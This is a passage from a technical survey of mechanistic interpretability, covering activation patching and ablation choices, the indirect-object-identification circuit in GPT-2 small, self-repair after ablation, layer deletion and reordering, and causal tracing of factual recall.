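Even the order of averaging affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio, while Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by taking each prompt's ratio before averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is 538%, because the second prompt alone gives 1,000%. In the real data, some prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of percent. A single prompt's ratio is therefore unreliable when the full model is nearly undecided. But the ratios also varied widely among ordinary prompts, which suggests that the circuit matches the model better on average than on individual prompts.

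Some of these disagreements have no right answer, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer built from a known program. The transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Counterfactual ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only with the ablation method used to measure it.

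### Patching a single direction

If features are directions, researchers may want to patch one direction instead of a whole component. For a unit vector $v$, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation to

$$a_B + \big(v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B\big)\, v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has a weight of zero and the second is always zero.

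Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch carries this difference over to the second unit, which is normally dormant but connected to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that encodes whether the right name comes first or second. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden activations have no effect on its output, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly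 increased the logit difference. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to exclude dimensions that later weights ignore. In the toy network, they applied the removal test to the third unit, which fully accounts for the output. Patching only the part that remained gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejected that unit.

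However, this result depends on the vector's length. The remaining part is shorter than a unit vector, but the patching formula requires unit length. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The suspicious direction then passes too, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the network's single output. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

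Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% could count as a 50% reduction in the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component is significant if patching it consistently removes half the logit difference, even if that doesn't change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly say that such a direction may only produce one memorised answer.

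The two groups agree that this MLP layer does little to explain how the model tracks the names' positions. They disagree about whether it contains real representations that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that cancellation is possible, but they found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is their best evidence, because a direction that exists with random weights can't show what the layer learned in training. They recommend patching the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through, and testing a direction by more than its effect on the answer.

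### Current practice

Recent work follows much of this advice. "Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models" uses counterfactual prompts and the logit difference. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, offers patching in both directions and labels the two directions as tests of necessity and sufficiency. Its clean and corrupted inputs come from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For cases without such a pair, it also includes zero ablation, with a warning that this method puts the model in an unnatural state.

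*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and path patching, testing the result on new prompts, and patching unrelated activations as a control. These tests require many runs of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects of patches from gradients. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

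## A full circuit: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" has become a standard test case for circuit analysis. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates, varying the names, places and objects at random and the order of the two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

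A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that they believe carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Marks the word as coming after "John" |
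| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Same as duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
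| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the name's logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits. They first path-patched each head's direct connection to the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

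The first three are the name movers, which put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy any name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with under 20% for an average head. On the task's prompts, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

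The copy score is good evidence because it tests the head's weights on names in general. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also classified all three heads as copying names, based on their weights.

### The heads that steer attention

Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the choice between names depends on what directs their attention. To find what directs it, Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that mattered, called the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

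These heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". They could be passing on a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid, a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid, or both. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' output with output from the same heads on altered prompts. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first mention is now where the original prompt has "Mary". Output from such prompts therefore carries the original token signal and an inverted position signal. The replacement lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average.

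| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues approximate these results with

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself. All six measured values are slightly above the formula's, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of the preference seems to depend on neither signal.

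The S-inhibition heads hardly need to attend to the first "John", because other heads have already copied its position to the second. The researchers found these other heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads, by patching the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John". Replacing the output of these heads with their output from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using their output from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So these two classes supply the position signal but not the token signal.

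The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, which mark "went" as the word after "John". An induction head at the second "John" would normally help predict another "went", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how, and for lack of time they skipped some checks on the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads.

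Most of these heads also behave as labelled on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 have the two highest scores for attending to the previous token, 5.5 and 6.9 are among the top five induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 are among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token. The evidence is weaker for 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which the researchers call "fuzzy" because their attention is more spread out. Head 0.10 failed the random-token test, though it does attend back to repeated names on web text.

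### Negative name movers and copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names as name movers do, but they lower the logits of those names. With the sign of their OV matrices reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid a high loss when the model is wrong.

McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 performs copy suppression on ordinary text, which explains this behaviour better. Here the name movers have written "Mary" into the residual stream at "to", so the model is about to repeat it. The head attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers the word's logit. The head's weights support both steps. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten or so that the head suppresses most. When the query is the direction that predicts a token, the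 best-matching key belongs to the same token 95.7% of the time, although this test simplifies the head's real inputs. The head therefore suppresses copying in general and has no special role in choosing names. It lowers the right answer in this task because that answer is a copied word.

This doesn't rule out hedging as the reason such heads form. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, while most heads increase it, but McDougall and colleagues say the reduction could be a side effect.

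A negative head can also help with the task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on the 24-layer GPT-2 medium and found one active negative head, 19.1. It attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

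### Why the model survives losing its name movers

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers repeated the path patching on the ablated model and took the eight heads with the largest direct effects that weren't already in another class, a cut-off they admit was arbitrary. Of these backup name movers, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, one mostly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John".

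Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found better evidence for the group. They measured the effect of ablating each remaining head, both with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. With the name movers removed, holding the heads found by this method at their original outputs made the logit difference fall sharply, which shows that the change in these heads preserves the answer.

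Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But part of the compensation needs no backup mechanism. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop writing "Mary". They also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in models trained without dropout. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to names, so when that output disappears, the backup heads attend to names more and copy them more.

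Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads don't switch on after damage at all. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of an important component's signal, from 1 in the normal run, through 0 at a neutral midpoint, to −1 for the signal from a contrasting prompt. A later component's contribution to the answer then follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

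Suppose a head has $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$. It contributes nothing in the normal run, because its constant 0.5 toward the answer cancels the $-0.5$ it adds in response to the signal. Without the signal, it contributes 0.5. From the ablation alone, an inactive head would seem to have become active, although it follows the same rule in both runs.

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. This explanation is simpler than a backup system that detects failure, and it fits copy suppression well. However, it doesn't explain the other three heads, and a straight line describes how a head responds but not the attention mechanism that produces the response.

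### How the circuit scored

With the other heads ablated, the 26-head circuit had a logit difference about 0.46 below the full model's, so it was 87% faithful. Miller and colleagues showed that this figure changes considerably with the ablation method.

Completeness was the circuit's weak point. When Wang and colleagues removed random groups of heads, or whole classes, from both the circuit and the model, the logit differences of the two stayed close. But when they built groups one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These groups mix several classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The model therefore has ways to do the task that the circuit lacks, but it is hard to tell from these groups what they are.

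Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. With the other two duplicate-token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the full model's score, in the situations chosen for testing them.

A simpler circuit raises doubts about how much these scores prove. Wang and colleagues built it from 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition and previous-token heads, and two heads each from the duplicate-token and induction classes. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. It did worse than the larger circuit when the researchers removed random groups or whole classes of heads, which is the main evidence for including the other 13. When they searched for damaging groups, both circuits had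 similarly large gaps. Gong and colleagues reduced the incompleteness of a circuit without backups from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding their method's highest-ranked heads, so better searches can fill part of the gap.

The circuit also doesn't explain the MLP layers. The tests kept all 12 running, and path patching counted a head's effect as "direct" even if it passed through them. Removing the first MLP layer reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing any one of the others did little, but removing all 11 gave a logit difference of −1.1, so they clearly matter as a group. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP layers to future work.

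### What the position signal contains

Adding text before the sentence didn't change the position signal's effect, so the signal can't depend on absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". Later work with sparse autoencoders found that it instead encodes whether the repeated name comes before or after "and".

The evidence came from features in the output of the layer 5 attention heads at the second "John". Three of these features clearly affected the answer, and all three respond to repeated words. Two respond when the earlier mention came before "and", and the third responds when it came after. Most of their activity came from induction head 5.5. This makes sense for prompts in which the repeated name comes first, because an induction head attends to the word after the earlier mention, which in these prompts is "and".

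The researchers then tested the idea without the autoencoder. They used prompts with different names and with extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". From these prompts they took the outputs of the attention layers that contain the induction heads and inserted them into the original run. This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation, which rules out distance as the main signal. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43% remained, so "and" matters a lot but may not be the only cue. The original templates could not have revealed this because they always join the names with "and".

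Tracing individual prompts led to a similar conclusion. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the singular vectors of each head's QK matrix to split its attention score in this task into 64 terms. Usually 20 or fewer accounted for the score, and often just two or three. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which uses these vectors to trace a circuit from a single run. It starts with a head attending to a token and ranks earlier components' contributions along each vector. It then removes the most influential contributions until the attention falls below a threshold, and repeats the process for the heads that made them.

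GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order of the names, and the rest of the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the clusters followed the wording instead. Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small received very different signals in the model's two clusters. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeller described as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which makes 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, it can't be the second item, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

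The sparse-autoencoder work also found that head 8.6 draws attention towards the right name when that name comes second. The label "S-inhibition" is therefore partly wrong for half of the prompts, because the head helps select "Kelly" as well as avoid "Jack". Two different methods support this conclusion, which matters because the ACC++ labels come from a language model and Franco and colleagues consider them only suggestive. ACC++ also stops at MLP layers, so it doesn't fill that gap in the original account.

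### The same heads in another task

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the circuit is specific to names. After reproducing it in GPT-2 medium, they analysed a second task, in which the prompt says that a table holds "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and the model has to give the pencil's colour. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and later ones copy an answer from the context. But in the colour task the repeated word "pencil" helps direct the mover heads to the right colour, whereas in the name task repetition steers them away from the repeated name.

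GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all three colours, so they didn't help. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as the name circuit predicts. This is strong evidence that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads is a general mechanism for choosing among options, although the model didn't apply it properly here without the adjustment.

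### How much of the account still stands

The outline, in which late heads copy a name and earlier heads steer them by detecting which name is a repeat, has held up well. It also led Wang and colleagues to predict correctly that the model would make more mistakes if both names were repeated. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They concede that one could think of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

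The list of 26 heads is a less reliable guide to the model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the circuit on prompts that repeat the right name. By its own logic, the circuit should confuse the two names on these prompts, but it was almost perfectly accurate and did better than the full model. This is probably because the circuit keeps the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", so ablating everything else would remove the signal that "Mary" is also repeated.

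Even on the original task, the circuit matches the model well on average but differs greatly on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which the two differ most and found very different outputs, some of them in romantic contexts. The size of the circuit is also uncertain. ACC++ traces for single prompts in GPT-2 small have 85 nodes on average, while *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the activations of three heads can be enough to carry over the answer from another prompt. These numbers measure different things, since a few heads can carry the answer while many more help to compute it. The 26 heads are best read as the main components of an average over two somewhat different mechanisms, one for each order of the names.

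## Deleting and reordering whole layers

GPT-2 small still picks the right name without its three name mover heads, because other heads make up for them. Most language models also keep working reasonably well when researchers delete a whole layer, including all its heads and its MLP, or swap two neighbouring layers.

### Which layers a model can lose

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models they deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbours, without any retraining. If the residual stream $x$ enters layer $f$ and then layer $g$, the results are

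$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal:}\quad & x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big)\\
\text{swapped:}\quad & x + g(x) + f\big(x + g(x)\big)\\
f\text{ deleted:}\quad & x + g(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Swapping two layers keeps both and changes only their inputs. If neither layer used the other's output, the swap would have no effect, but deleting $f$ would still remove $f(x)$.

Deleting a layer away from the two ends of the model, or swapping it with a neighbour, left the top token unchanged 72–95% of the time. Swaps did less damage than deletions there, which suggests some neighbouring layers can work in either order. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

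*No Free Swap* (2026) reports a similar contrast on standard benchmarks. Deleting layer 5 of GPT-2 medium lowered mean accuracy by 1.6%, while deleting the first layer lowered it by 18.0%. The losses accumulate when several layers are deleted. Qwen3-8B kept only 80.7% of its accuracy after the researchers deleted five of its 36 layers, even though they had picked layers that were easy to interchange.

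### Four proposed stages

The sensitivity of the first and last layers led Lad and colleagues to propose that models work in four stages. They also found that neighbouring layers have similar outputs and form blocks, which fits this idea.

| Stage | Where | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Builds features that depend on context |
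| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turns features into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removes features and candidates that no longer help |

The best evidence for detokenization comes from attention. Heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece, but doesn't show this pattern on unrelated tokens. The deletion results are weaker evidence, because deleting the first layer would ruin the predictions whether or not that layer joins tokens. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, so deleting it gives every later layer an unfamiliar kind of input.

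To look for feature engineering, researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed very uncertain predictions. The model therefore represents the word's meaning before it settles on a next token, although a classifier can't show that the model uses this information.

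The evidence for prediction ensembling comes from neurons whose output weights strongly raise the logits of a few tokens. These "prediction neurons" appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of its depth. The decoded predictions approach the final one fastest in the layers where these neurons become common. Classifiers using several of these neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than classifiers using only one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. But answering a single yes/no question is much easier than predicting the next token, so this doesn't show that the model combines the neurons in the same way.

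"Suppression neurons", which lower the logits of particular tokens, become more common near the end. To test sharpening, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half made the final predictions more confident, and repeating layers at 80–90% depth also improved benchmark scores. The increased confidence is good evidence that late layers narrow the distribution, but the benchmark gains are harder to interpret because repeating early layers can help too. In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) found that duplicating a short block of layers raised the scores of four models with up to 3 billion parameters by 0.4 to 10 percentage points on 250 questions, where 0.4 points is one question. Two models with over 7 billion parameters lost 1.6 and 5.6 points.

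The boundaries between the stages are not sharp. Lad and colleagues say that several stages can occur in one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths. An earlier preprint called the account a framework, but the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls it a hypothesis. "Hypothesis" is the better word because most of the evidence is averages that rise or fall gradually with depth.

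### Whether deeper models compute more

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones generally perform better, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, they investigated whether the additional layers build new computations on earlier results or spread the same work over smaller steps.

Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems, because earlier studies had found maths especially sensitive to missing layers. They skipped one layer, let the rest of the model run, and measured how much each later layer $l$ changed what it added to the residual stream:

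$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

Here $c_l$ is the layer's normal contribution and $\bar{c}_l$ is its contribution after the skip. The maximum is taken over tokens and prompts so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the output about as strongly. The researchers then skipped a layer only at the tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore seems to refine the prediction for the current token without producing results that later tokens reuse. This fits the logit lens results, where predictions start to approach the final one at about the same depth.

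If models solve problems step by step through their layers, harder problems should make more use of late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

In a four-layer model, $d$ is 2 if the layers have importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 3 if that order is reversed. In tests with 20 examples per level, $d$ did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions.

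Finally, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model completed the smaller model's computation early and used its remaining layers for new computation, the smaller model's last layers should have matched the larger model's middle layers. They conclude that deeper models mostly spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) supports this, finding that the share of layers in effective use stays stable as models grow.

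The evidence for stretching is fairly good, but it doesn't rule out some new computation. A linear map shows what two models have in common, and the larger model could do additional work in the part the map fails to predict. The depth score measures effects on later tokens, so it would miss extra work that matters only for the current one. Curth and colleagues found some signs that models use more layers for longer chains of reasoning when they controlled difficulty more finely. Csordás and colleagues themselves found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, so the architecture doesn't prevent models from doing this.

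### How later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a component in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did less damage than losing only its direct contribution to the answer would. One might expect at least as much damage, since later components may need its output too.

"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played. It ablated each layer's attention or MLP by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. It then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Many late MLP layers normally lower the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers,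 these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost contribution and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair.

A made-up example shows how this affects an ablation. The numbers are contributions to the right token's logit.

| Component | Normal run | Head A ablated |
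|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later head B | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Later MLP layer | −0.6 | 0 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The ablation lowers the logit by only 0.6, although head A contributed 2.0. Two effects make up the 1.4 difference. In the normal run, the MLP layer cancels 0.6 of A's contribution, and this cancellation stops when A is ablated. Head B supplies the other 0.8, but only when A is missing. Head A's net contribution in the normal run is therefore 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is less than its direct contribution of 2.0 but more than the 0.6 measured by ablation. A researcher who ranked heads by ablation might dismiss A, even though the model relies on it in normal runs.

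### How much comes from layer normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They found it in several model families, and part of it needs no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head's output usually makes the final residual stream smaller. The last normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no heads or MLP layers after it, the change in the right token's logit is

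$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is then 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the loss.

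Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output from other text. Among the tokens where the head contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91%, compared with 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme percentages to compute it.

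Some of the rest comes from neurons that stop cancelling the missing head's output, as the MLP layer does in the example. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons that do this vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

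Compensation also varies greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeds the original loss. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can tolerate much of this, because a few components matter far more than the rest and partial compensation rarely hides them, though it is more likely to hide borderline components. To limit the compensation caused by changes in the normalization divisor, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed. Deleting a layer zero-ablates everything in it, so it is particularly prone to this effect.

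It is still unclear why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components correct errors in the provisional answer held in the residual stream, so a later component can do a job that an earlier one left undone. This would explain the backup name movers well, but it fits less well with other heads, such as previous-token and induction heads, which don't seem to have replacements.

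### Corrections without any ablation

Layers also partly cancel each other's output in an unmodified model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions (mean cosine similarity of about −0.2), while layers further apart did not.

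Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of one layer's output to check that the next layer was responding to it. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that strength. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, as if to replace it. The next layer cancelled the earlier output almost completely along some directions and increased it by about half along others.

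The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer uses more context to remove the wrong ones. If so, deleting a layer removes some output that the next layer would have cancelled anyway, so the deletion can have a small effect even if the layer was active. But GPT-2 shows no such pattern between neighbouring layers and still works when layers are deleted, so these corrections can't be the only source of robustness.

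### What a harmless deletion can mean

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model might use its layers. They might build increasingly abstract representations, refine an answer in small steps, or act like similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. With 40 equally good, independent estimators, removing one would increase the variance of the average error by only 2.6%. Removing one small refinement would also do little harm. Removing a layer that builds on earlier results should do more harm, but later layers may compensate for it. A small effect from deleting a layer is therefore compatible with all three.

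How well a model tolerates losing layers also depends on the test. Csordás and colleagues point to earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers caused little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but a larger loss on maths. Different tokens may also need different layers. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that chooses which layers to skip for each token. With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used on average 53% of its layers on prompt tokens and 43% on response tokens in MMLU, and its score fell only from 61.2 to 60.4. Because the skipped layers can vary from token to token, this result doesn't show that the same half of the model is always dispensable.

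Even when deleting a layer causes damage, the result doesn't show which computation was lost. Deleting layer 9 of GPT-2 small, for example, would remove two name movers, two of their backups, eight other heads and an MLP layer at once.

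## Where factual recall happens

To complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to get "Seattle" from its weights. It can't copy the answer the way GPT-2 small copies "Mary", because the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (the city it is in) and an attribute (Seattle).

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. To corrupt the prompt, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. They then restore one activation from the normal run, such as the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15. The indirect effect of that activation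 is

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% with noise. The table shows how much of this loss the researchers recovered at the most effective places.

| Restored | Position | Layers | Recovery (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
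| Residual stream | Subject's last token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Subject's last token | Ten, around 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Subject's last token | Ten | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Prompt's last token | Ten, around 32 | 8.0 |

The effect at the prompt's last token is expected because the model has to produce the answer there. The new finding was an effect at an earlier site, the end of the subject's name, where MLP layers matter much more than attention. The information seems to build up over several layers, since restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect and the researchers had to restore ten at a time.

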